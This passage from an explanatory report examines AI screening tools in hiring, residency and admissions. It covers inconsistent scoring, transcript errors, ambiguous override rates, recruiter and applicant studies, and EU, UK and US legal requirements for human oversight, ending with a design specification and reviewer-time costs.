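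The tool's reasons were worse than its decisions. Among projects that both the tool and staff had failed, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong in 53% of cases. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve decided it was not ready to use them as feedback. A wrong reason for a correct rejection doesn't harm the funder, but it may lead an applicant to spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

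Staff rejected 59% to 73% of the projects marked "to review", depending on the category, and only 3% of all projects with that mark reached the semi-final. MIT Solve is therefore considering letting the tool reject more projects on its own. That seems reasonable when so few of them reach the semi-final, but it would be riskier for a care provider that eventually hires a third of the applicants its software is unsure about.

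### Identical CVs with different scores

Checking decisions one at a time can't show whether the software would make the same decision twice. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) describes a test of this on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. In January and February 2026, the campaign group's staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent each set the same CV ten times.

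Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. In a second round of tests, the staff set a cut-off of 6, and only two of the identical legal officer CVs scored below it. The platform then failed to apply the cut-off properly. It left those two unsorted, along with a third that had scored 7, and it rejected two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's own CV, giving it 28% in eight cases out of ten, but it gave a version written by ChatGPT 55% once and 78% another time.

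Talenteria also offers automated video interviews, which more closely resemble how an employer might assess values. Staff read the same scripted answers in every session, but the scores for the legal officer ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. In some sessions the automated interviewer repeated a question or stopped speaking until the candidate prompted it.

Both platforms gave higher scores to the CVs that ChatGPT had written, even though these still contained placeholders, including one where the degree should be. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) shows that staff had pasted the entire job advertisement into the request to ChatGPT, so the CVs probably scored well because they repeated the advertisement's wording. This weakens the evidence that the platforms favour machine-written text in general.

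The tests were small, using two people's CVs on free trial accounts. Talenteria has since replaced a GPT-4-generation model with GPT-5 and added a way for recruiters to replace the software's score with their own, which neither platform offered at the time. Talenteria (2026) replied that qualified human reviewers sometimes weigh the same CV differently too. That is true, as the low reliability of interviewers shows, and an employer should compare the two before faulting the software. But a recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 isn't told that another run might have produced a 7.2.

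This kind of noise is easy to reduce by averaging several runs. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging four runs halves the typical error. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the software makes every time, such as rewarding an applicant for copying the advertisement.

### Wrong grades in medical residency selection

Screening software can get even plain facts wrong. Some American hospitals use a tool called Cortex, from the company Thalamus, to screen new doctors applying for residency, their specialist training. Medical schools use more than 40 different grading scales, so Cortex extracts the grades from each transcript and converts them to a common scale. In autumn 2025, users noticed that some of the displayed grades were wrong.

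Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributes the errors to badly scanned or misaligned documents and reports that the corrected tool is more than 99.3% accurate. The original transcripts were correct and available throughout. Only about 10% of programmes had used Cortex to select applicants by then, and Thalamus knew of no evidence that the errors had reduced anyone's chance of an interview.

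An accuracy of 99.3% per grade can leave more than 0.7% of applicants with an error, because each applicant has several grades. If an applicant has seven grades and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993⁷, or about 5%. If the errors cluster in a few bad scans, fewer applicants are affected, but each of them has more wrong grades.

Thalamus had received only 10 reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, and in every case the reviewers had found the right grade in the original documents. This is almost bound to be true of reported errors, because a reviewer who trusts the grade on the screen doesn't open the transcript and so doesn't notice a mistake. Applicants couldn't catch the mistakes either, because Thalamus chose not to write to all of them for fear of causing panic. It later apologised to those who had wanted wider notice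 and promised a portal where applicants can see and confirm their own data.

Another complaint about Cortex remains unresolved. According to Futurism, a medical student who had taken time off for medical reasons suspected the tool was causing his applications to fail. He tried to reverse-engineer it and found that his reconstruction scored applications much lower when they described such leave as voluntary than when they gave the medical circumstances. Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked any applicants in that round. An outsider's reconstruction can't show how the real product behaves, and settling the dispute would require records of what each programme saw. The AAMC, the association of American medical colleges that runs the application service, says Cortex uses AI to read personal statements as well as grades.

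Without such tools, applications do not always get a careful human reading. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* cites an analysis of more than 6,400 residency applications, which found that the workload may help explain why nearly half received no holistic review.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

An employer checking whether people are supervising its tool will probably start by counting overrides, but that count includes only the cases where someone looked and disagreed. Thalamus's error reports have the same weakness. In an invented example, three reviewers each handle 1,000 files and override the tool 40 times.

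| Reviewer | Tool's mistakes | Overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and catches every mistake | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Reads one file in five and catches the mistakes there | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Overrides 40 files at random | 200 | 40 | 224 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 4%. The first has a good tool and pays attention, while the second has a poor tool and rarely pays attention. The third makes decisions worse, because eight of her 40 overrides correct a mistake and the other 32 create one.

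The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably letting software make decisions on its own. Most of these employers believed they were not, because a manager clicked to accept or reject each candidate. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes frequent signs that managers concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low scorers. The employers had volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical, and the ICO did not study what happened to the applicants. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

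An overall override rate can hide the fact that a manager never reviews the applicants a tool marks for rejection. Suppose a tool marks 300 applicants green and 700 red. A manager reads all the greens and turns down 60 of them, but rejects every red unread. Her overall override rate is 6%, which looks like moderate supervision, but it is 20% for the greens and zero for the reds. She may have turned down the 60 greens only because she had 240 places to fill, not because she disagreed with the tool.

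The exception rate also needs a benchmark. In the earlier example with 10 greens and 10 yellows, a manager who ignored the colours and picked five people at random would have an average exception rate of about 39%. An employer who expected such a manager to score 100% would see 39% and think she mostly followed the test. A tool trained to imitate an employer's past decisions will be overridden rarely because it agrees with the people who use it, including where they are biased.

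Auditors can detect the worst inattention from records of how long reviewers spent on each file and whether they opened the applicant's statement. A better check is to have other selectors reread a sample of files without seeing the tool's score, including files where the first reviewer accepted its advice. Suppose these second readers disagree with the tool on 20% of files and with one another on 20%. The tool then agrees with selectors about as often as they agree with one another. But if the first reviewer overrode the tool on only 4% of files, she probably accepted its advice on most of the files where she would otherwise have disagreed.

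## Interviews and surveys of selectors and applicants

Records show which button a selector clicked, but not what she thought she was doing or what software had done to the file before it reached her. Researchers have tried to learn this by asking selectors and sometimes watching them work. They have also asked applicants what kind of process they would accept.

### Recruiters who feel in control

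For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in their hiring. The interviews took place between September and December 2025. The recruiters worked in eight sectors, including health care and non-profit organisations, but the study doesn't report how any of them judged compassion or integrity.

Most of the recruiters felt that they alone made the decisions. One director of recruitment said that his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". But he also said that Google's Gemini transcribed conversations with hiring managers about each job and turned them into interview questions and scoring rubrics, which his team usually changed very little. Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" because it had already determined much of what would count as a good applicant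 before anyone met the applicants.

Other recruiters gave up more control. One used a tool to filter applications and saw no need to check which ones it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, whom she said she could send on to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because the agent followed her instructions and she was responsible for the result. Choosing the criteria does give a recruiter control, but only if somebody checks that the software applies them as intended.

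Software also affected what hiring managers learned from interviews. One recruiter pasted an AI summary of each interview into the applicant's file. The full transcript was available, but he said people very rarely looked at it.

The director said his team had ranked candidates using a rubric that the software had written and nobody had reviewed. The team had missed that item seven did not belong there. Suppose a care home scores applicants out of 5 on ten qualities, and the software has added "speaks confidently", which the care home never asked for. A quiet applicant who scores 1 on this falls four marks behind a talkative one who scores 5. Counting overrides wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a rubric doesn't recommend anyone, and a selector could apply it to every applicant without ever disagreeing with the software.

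Surati and colleagues didn't compare decisions made with and without these tools, so they can't say how many applicants would have had a different result. They also interviewed only people who used generative AI, and they recruited 19 of the 22 by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how common they are.

### A return to gut feeling

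Many of the recruiters had little choice about using AI. One said her company was making AI use a goal for every department for the following year. Others felt they had to keep up with applicants, who were using AI to send more applications and match their résumés to job descriptions. Some recruiters had become suspicious of perfect matches, and one treated words in bold as a warning sign.

As they lost trust in written applications, several recruiters fell back on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks", especially to judge whether someone would fit the company's culture, which they thought AI couldn't do. Culture fit is the closest these interviews come to values-based selection, and it shows how easily such selection can go wrong. A recruiter who knows a team well may have a useful sense of who would do well in it. But without an agreed definition or a scoring guide, she may prefer people like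 herself. One recruiter admitted that her own bias was "so imbued" in her company's hiring.

At one company, AI worked against a selector's prejudice. The head of the company hadn't wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew them. ChatGPT put the applicant on its shortlist, and the applicant did very well on the take-home assessments and got the job. This is only one story, and the assessments may have mattered more than ChatGPT did.

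Recruiters may also gradually lose the skills they need to check the software. One with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it. Another, who compared herself to someone reading from a prompter, used it to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, so she would struggle to notice if a question made no sense. But some recruiters had learned from AI, including one who could now write spreadsheet formulas by herself.

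The evidence on whether AI saved time or improved hiring is mixed. One recruiter said it saved 60% of the day, while others described only small gains. Surati and colleagues also report that AI may be leading to worse hires and higher staff turnover, but they quote only one recruiter as evidence of higher turnover.

### Seven months inside a company

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Ethnographers reduce this problem by watching people at work for a long time. For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent 726 hours over seven months observing graduate recruitment at a multinational they call MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people applied each year for 100 trainee jobs.

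MultiCo's personnel team already worked hard to prevent bias. It removed CVs before assessments and challenged managers who rejected someone for poor "cultural fit" but could not explain why. In 2018 the company replaced its reasoning tests with computer games that were supposed to measure traits such as assertiveness. The software compared each applicant's results with those of MultiCo's top performers and gave a percentage match.

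A pilot gave the company weak evidence that it needed the tool. Assessors had tended to choose extraverts, yet the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The personnel team took this as a sign of bias and told managers about it at every final selection panel. But MultiCo had asked only 40 top performers to take part, and had picked them by their appraisal scores, which may also have been biased. The vendor also advertised that its product assessed more than 150 skills and traits. If two groups were identical on 150 traits, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce seven or eight false differences on average.

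The team kept a person involved at every stage, but at the first stage staff rejected applicants by hand using the software's score and a fixed threshold, just as the software would have done. Human involvement affected decisions only when people broke this rule. After the launch, the personnel team departed from the threshold, managers overruled the software's assessments, and some applicants complained or tried to game the tests. The company's data scientists blamed users for using the tool incorrectly.

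Van den Broek and colleagues argue that the tool exposed hidden disagreements at MultiCo, where everyone had seemed to agree on what fairness meant. A fixed threshold treats everyone consistently, but it leaves no room to correct a mistake about one person. People had been able to support both consistency and correction, but with the software they had to choose.

Developers face a similar problem when they try to do without selectors' knowledge. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), the same three researchers followed a team building a hiring tool for two years. The developers had planned to keep recruitment experts out of the process but ended up alternately excluding and including the experts' knowledge.

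### Professionals who put their employer first

After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals gave hour-long interviews and seven took part in group workshops. The Centre's report gives the number of interviewees who worked in human resources as nine in one place and four in another, so it's unclear how much of what the interviewees said concerns hiring.

The professionals were happy for AI to analyse data, but trusted themselves more to judge soft qualities and individual circumstances. Some also thought that they could see how an applicant's characteristics fitted together, whereas the AI just added them up. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the model could also take combinations into account. The on-screen explanation showed a separate grade for each characteristic, which made the model look simpler than it was and gave the professionals a false reason to prefer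 their own judgement.

When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, the professionals generally sided with the company. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it suited the company's strategy. One banker said that a bank exists "to make money, not to help people". Most didn't know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination.

This is a problem for any employer that relies on individual recruiters to catch a biased tool by following their consciences. A care provider might say it hires for compassion but praise its recruiters only for filling shifts quickly. If a tool favours applicants who can start soonest, those recruiters will probably see nothing to correct.

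The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. In the workshops, people from finance were especially keen on feedback, since a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays. Some professionals wanted explanations partly to reassure themselves that their decisions were right, but explanations used this way are poorly suited to revealing mistakes.

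### How job seekers choose between hiring systems

Applicants have different interests from selectors, but asking them directly what they want isn't very informative, because most would say yes to every safeguard on a list. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between packages. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) describes one with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be judged by.

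The researchers described every system by the same six features and set each feature at random. In one pair, the first system might let AI decide alone, wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and offer an appeal, while the second might leave the decision to a person, wrongly reject 30% and offer no appeal. A single choice between them can't show which feature mattered. Over thousands of pairs, however, systems with and without an appeal are alike on average in the other five features, so the difference in how often people choose them is the effect of the appeal.

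| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 points |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| A person reviews rejections on appeal | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can opt for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
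| A meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

People choose one system from every pair, so the average system is chosen 50% of the time. The first two rows therefore imply that people chose systems in which AI decided alone about 32% of the time, and systems in which AI only made suggestions about 61% of the time. These averages don't measure how many people hold each view. A feature can score well because a minority care about it intensely, even if most people are slightly against it.

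Having a human make the decision affected choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which would spare 20 of every 100 qualified applicants. That is a lot to give up for human involvement, given how often selectors fail to correct a tool's mistakes.

The job seekers may not have considered what the person would do in each system. When AI screens first, nobody reads the applications it rejects, so the person can't correct any wrongful rejections. Yet the job seekers preferred a system in which AI made suggestions by only 3 points over one in which it screened first, and this gap didn't grow as the error rate rose.

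### Safeguards and the error rate

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why applicants value safeguards. They found that an appeal had nearly the same effect on applicants' choices at different error rates. If appeals mattered only because they correct mistakes, their effect should have grown with the error rate. For example, if appeals reversed half of wrongful rejections, they would help five of every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10% and 15 at a rate of 30%. The effects of the opt-out and the bias audit also held steady, within a margin of 5 points that the researchers had set in advance.

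The effect of human involvement showed no sign of increasing with the error rate, as would be expected if people valued it for correcting errors. The effect was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% was not significant under a different statistical model, so it doesn't show that people lose interest in human involvement as errors rise.

The researchers suggest that applicants value these procedures partly for their own sake, as a sign of respect. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Respondents may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. They may also have counted the attractive features on each side without thinking about how an appeal and an error rate interact, which would produce the same steady pattern. This could happen if they hurried through the eight pairs, and the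 average payment of 84p, at about £10.22 an hour, implies that the survey took only around five minutes.

### When words and behaviour disagree

The Joint Research Centre compared what professionals said with what they did. After making their choices, the 951 who had used a tool rated how much they had relied on it. Their ratings were not significantly related to how often they had followed its recommendations. They also rated the fair and discriminatory tools as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

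The preferences the professionals had stated beforehand were more informative, because those did match their choices. So they had some insight into what they wanted in an applicant, but little into how the tool had influenced them. An employer can reasonably ask selectors how much weight compassion should have, but will learn very little by asking how much they rely on the software.

The recruiters' feeling of control could be wrong for the same reason, but it isn't always wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a live admissions trial in which showing officers a higher score had at most a small effect on an applicant's chances. But those officers had full files to read, and software hadn't written their criteria or summarised the evidence for them.

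Applicants' behaviour also differs from what they say. The job seekers strongly preferred a human decision, but in Avery and colleagues' experiment, telling real applicants that AI would assess their answers made little difference to whether they continued. The two results are compatible because the job seekers compared two systems without giving anything up, whereas a real applicant who objects to AI usually has to give up the chance of the job.

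On a five-point scale, the job seekers in the survey rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. So even when an employer gets plenty of applications, its applicants may not accept how it chooses among them.

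## Design requirements in law and professional guidance

The law requires some safeguards for applicants, such as limits on rejecting people automatically, but leaves others to the employer, such as having selectors rate an applicant before they see the tool's score. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, and it gives providers and deployers separate duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the **provider** as whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name, and the **deployer** as whoever uses it. A hospital that buys a scoring tool is a deployer. A European university that built its own tool, as Purdue did with a language model, would probably be both.

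The EU AI Act covers organisations anywhere in the world if they use a tool's output in the EU. It would not normally cover a hospital in Leeds that screens applicants for jobs in Leeds. It exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a university covered by the Act would still have to comply when piloting a tool in a live admissions round.

### Which tools are high-risk

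The main duties concern high-risk systems, which include those intended for choosing job applicants or deciding admission to education. A tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In one European Commission example, recruiters can review and override a tool's ranking of candidates, but the tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. Software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers to decide whom to interview is also high-risk. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* page treats admissions in the same way, and its examples include a tool that assesses eligibility for scholarships.

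The Commission exempts software that does not materially affect the outcome, such as programs that check professional registrations, translate documents or schedule interviews. It also exempts tools used to look for bias in past decisions without influencing them.

Summaries of applications are harder to classify. A program that copies dates and grades into a table only prepares the file, but one that picks out evidence of compassion affects what the panel thinks. The exemptions also don't cover profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A values score seems to fit that description, so employers should assume it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such questions. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that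 what matters is whether the tool materially influences the decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets 2 December 2027 as the new start date for uses such as employment and education.

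Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned most software that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education. Software that rated an applicant's warmth from her tone of voice in an automated interview could break this rule. The ban would not cover software that scored only the transcript, because written words are not biometric data.

### Article 14 on human oversight

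Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The first of the five paragraphs in the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The second gives the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A vendor that instructs selectors to read every file can still foresee that some will approve a whole page of recommendations at once.

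The third paragraph requires the safeguards to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the software, for instance by hiding a score until the selector has entered her own. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of some files.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the system's overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented.

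| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | A tutor notices that every applicant since lunch has scored exactly 3 |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows her how often selectors accept planted errors |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 4 out of 5 describes an essay's fit with the rubric, not an 80% chance that the applicant is kind |
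| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews an applicant whom the tool marked as a fail |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | She halts the scoring when she finds that the software is misreading scanned pages |

The fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm a result separately, but this rule covers only software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, not selection tools.

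Clause (b) is unusual because it names a psychological bias in a law about products. But being aware of a bias may not be enough to resist it. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor tended to follow them, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study couldn't tell how much they had relied on a tool. A vendor could show a warning about automation bias on every screen without changing many decisions.

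The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can improve the display, but the university decides how long a tutor has to review 200 files.

Clause (d) gives overseers a power but does not require them to use it. A hospital could reject 700 applicants unread and still argue that it had complied with this clause, because a manager could have reversed any of the rejections. The Act therefore only partly achieves people's aims for oversight. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this partly to the division of duties between providers and deployers, the lack of rules on how organisations should run oversight, and the risk that explanations will increase overreliance.

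### What deployers must do

Deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out as the text stood in May 2026. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the data that goes into the system, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

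An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. Applicants must also be told that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them, though this duty does not require asking for their consent.

Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for selection. If a university scored an applicant in January and found a fault in the software in September, it might already have deleted the record of her score. The duty covers only these logs, so it doesn't require selectors to write down why they agreed or disagreed with the system.

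Public bodies and private providers of public services will have to assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the Commission has given to EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and do not average across rights. A university that used the method could not offset a serious risk of disability discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

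Rejected applicants may also be able to get an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects people in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not entitle them to a new decision.

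It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems, but not the part that contains Article 86. The right therefore seems to have applied since August 2026, while the definition it depends on won't apply until December 2027.

Data protection law already entitles applicants to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. AlgoSoc reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice read this as covering both the method and the reasons for a particular result. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court confirmed that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result.

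### When a human decision counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, lists contractual necessity and explicit consent among the exceptions. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to sift out irrelevant ones automatically. An employer that relies on contractual necessity or explicit consent must still let applicants obtain a human review, give their side and contest the decision.

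The Commission proposed relaxing this ban in November 2025. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The ban may apply to a vendor even when its client makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a values score that almost always determines who gets an interview could be an automated decision, even if someone at the hospital clicks to confirm each result.

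In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the equivalent rule. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and allows organisations to make more of these decisions than before, as long as they tell people, let them respond and offer a human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and religion. Values-based selection can easily involve both, since an applicant may say she wants to be a nurse because of her faith or her own depression. British employers must also comply with the Equality Act 2010, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

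No law specifies how many minutes or clicks make human involvement meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes a demanding definition in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025): oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. The document does not interpret the law, so an employer could fall short of this standard without breaking the law.

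Under this definition, an organisation can measure meaningful involvement by comparing decisions made with and without the selector. Many arrangements would fail that test, including those of the British employers whose managers rarely looked at candidates with low scores.

### American rules and the Workday case

American rules focus more on discrimination than on oversight. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, contrasts the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and explanation with the American emphasis on audits and unequal effects on different groups. The best known example is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Covered employers must have an independent auditor check a hiring tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

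The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require evidence that the score predicts good work. It applies only to tools that largely replace or heavily influence a person's judgement, so an employer that treats a score as one factor among several may decide it is exempt.

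Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell applicants when they use it. California's rules, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with six months under the EU AI Act.

The leading court case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and has argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed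 Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But the first makes it riskier for American vendors to rely on calling a score "only advisory". Even if a vendor is liable, that doesn't remove the employer's own liability.

### Turning the rules into a specification

An employer can write a specification for a tool by combining these rules with professional guidance and the experimental evidence. The table lists six requirements and what supports each one. The AI Act duties in the table take effect in December 2027.

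| Requirement | Law | Guidance | Experiments and other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values defined as observable behaviour | No specific rule | Health Education England, AAMC | Software matched human raters best when it scored criteria one at a time, with examples |
| Evidence beside each score | AI Act: overseers must be able to interpret the output | AAMC | Written rationales can weaken oversight, and quotations are largely untested |
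| No rejection without review | GDPR and UK law limit solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Data Protection Supervisor: involvement must be more than a formality | No direct test |
| Authority and time to override | AI Act requires authority but sets no minimum time | Data Protection Supervisor: sufficient time for review | No direct test of how much time is enough |
| Logged reasons | AI Act covers the system's logs, not selectors' reasons | AAMC: record the reasons for disagreements | People who have seen an AI's advice often repeat its arguments |
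| Appeal | GDPR and UK law provide for human review of many automated decisions | Data Protection Supervisor: use feedback from people affected | Job seekers value appeals, but the effect on errors is untested |

**Observable behaviour.** Health Education England warns that assessors may interpret "good communication skills" differently, and suggests indicators such as "summarises key messages". Another of its suggestions, "conveys confidence", is a poor choice because it still describes the assessor's impression. A rubric for compassion might include whether an applicant describes noticing someone's distress, responding to it, and finding out whether the response helped.

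The questions must give everyone a chance to show the behaviour. Health Education England recommends asking about "helping others" instead of volunteering, so that applicants who have never done unpaid work can answer. Software can reintroduce this problem. The AAMC's *Guide to Navigating AI Use Cases in Medical Education Selection* (2025) describes a tool that prioritises experiences described with words such as "lead" and "organize" over those described with "assist" and "observe". That may suit a leadership programme, but it may not suit the selection of care assistants, who spend much of their day assisting people.

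In the AAMC's main example, experienced reviewers score sample applications independently, then discuss their differences and agree on a rating for each. Software trained on these ratings scores new applicants on qualities such as empathy and highlights the passages each score is based on. Selectors then "quickly confirm or adjust" the results.

This is a good way to build a rubric, but the selector should see the highlighted passages and the rest of the application first, and see the score only after entering her own. The form also needs a box for "not enough evidence". In the AAMC's example, an imaginary applicant gets 1 out of 5 for teamwork because the personal story overshadowed the team's contributions. The applicant may have a poor attitude to teamwork, or the essay prompt may just have asked for a personal story.

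**No rejection without review.** Current law doesn't require a person to read every application, but a values-based employer should have a selector read the application itself before rejecting anyone on a values score, because these scores are uncertain and applicants can't easily contest them. Eligibility checks need less attention. If the software reports that a required certificate is missing, someone can open the file and confirm this in seconds.

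**Authority and time to override.** The Data Protection Supervisor says it is a mistake to assume that human operators have the authority to decide. An admissions assistant who can accept a recommendation alone but needs her manager's approval to reject it does not really have that authority. The Supervisor also warns organisations not to fall back on human oversight when they need someone to blame, citing the researcher Madeleine Elish. She calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

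The AAMC recommends recording the reasons when selectors and the software disagree, and using difficult cases in later training. The selector should write down the reason for her judgment before she sees the score. Someone also needs to check whether the selector or the software was right before the vendor retrains the model, or the model may learn the selectors' mistakes. The log should record the software version, since an update mid-round could give similar applicants different scores.

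An appeal needs a reviewer who took no part in the first decision and who reads the application before seeing the earlier scores. If a nursing course has filled all 80 places by the time an appeal succeeds, the applicant gains little, so the course should settle appeals before it makes its last offers or hold back a few places.

Buyers may struggle to check whether a product meets a specification like this. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the AI Act's requirements for providers into a list of questions. They found that a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to answer them. Its customers then know even less, so a buyer should ask for the answers before signing a contract and treat a missing answer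 as a reason to test the tool more thoroughly.

### How much reviewer time this takes

Most of these requirements cost selectors time. If *N* applications each need *r* readers for *m* minutes, the hours required are

*N* × *r* × *m* / 60

Reading 1,200 applications once each, at 5 minutes per application, takes 1,200 × 5 / 60 = 100 hours. Five selectors each reading for four hours a day could finish in a working week. Purdue's coordinator spent about four hours on the same number of applications.

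At 250 words a minute, a selector can read 1,250 words in five minutes, with no time left for scoring. A 2,000-word statement would take eight minutes just to read. The 100-hour figure therefore suits short statements, and an employer should time a few selectors on real applications before relying on it.

The other safeguards add to the total. Health Education England recommends more than one assessor to reduce the influence of bias, and a second reader for every application would double the time to 200 hours. A cheaper option is a second reading of a random tenth:

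| Task | Applications | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of every application | 1,200 | 5 | 100 |
| Second reading of a random tenth | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Appeals, if 50 applicants appeal | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | | | 127 |

At £25 an hour, this would cost about £2.65 per application, or £3,200 in total. That total is far more than the $25 Purdue paid to run its software, but small compared with the cost of training a nurse or replacing a care worker who leaves after a month.

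Using the tool to decide which applications selectors read would save less time than it seems. Suppose it recommends 300 applicants for interview and 900 for rejection. If selectors skip the 300, whom the university will meet anyway, reading the other 900 still takes 75 hours. Skipping the 900 instead would cut the total to 25 hours, but the applicants who most need the safeguard of a selector's reading would lose it.

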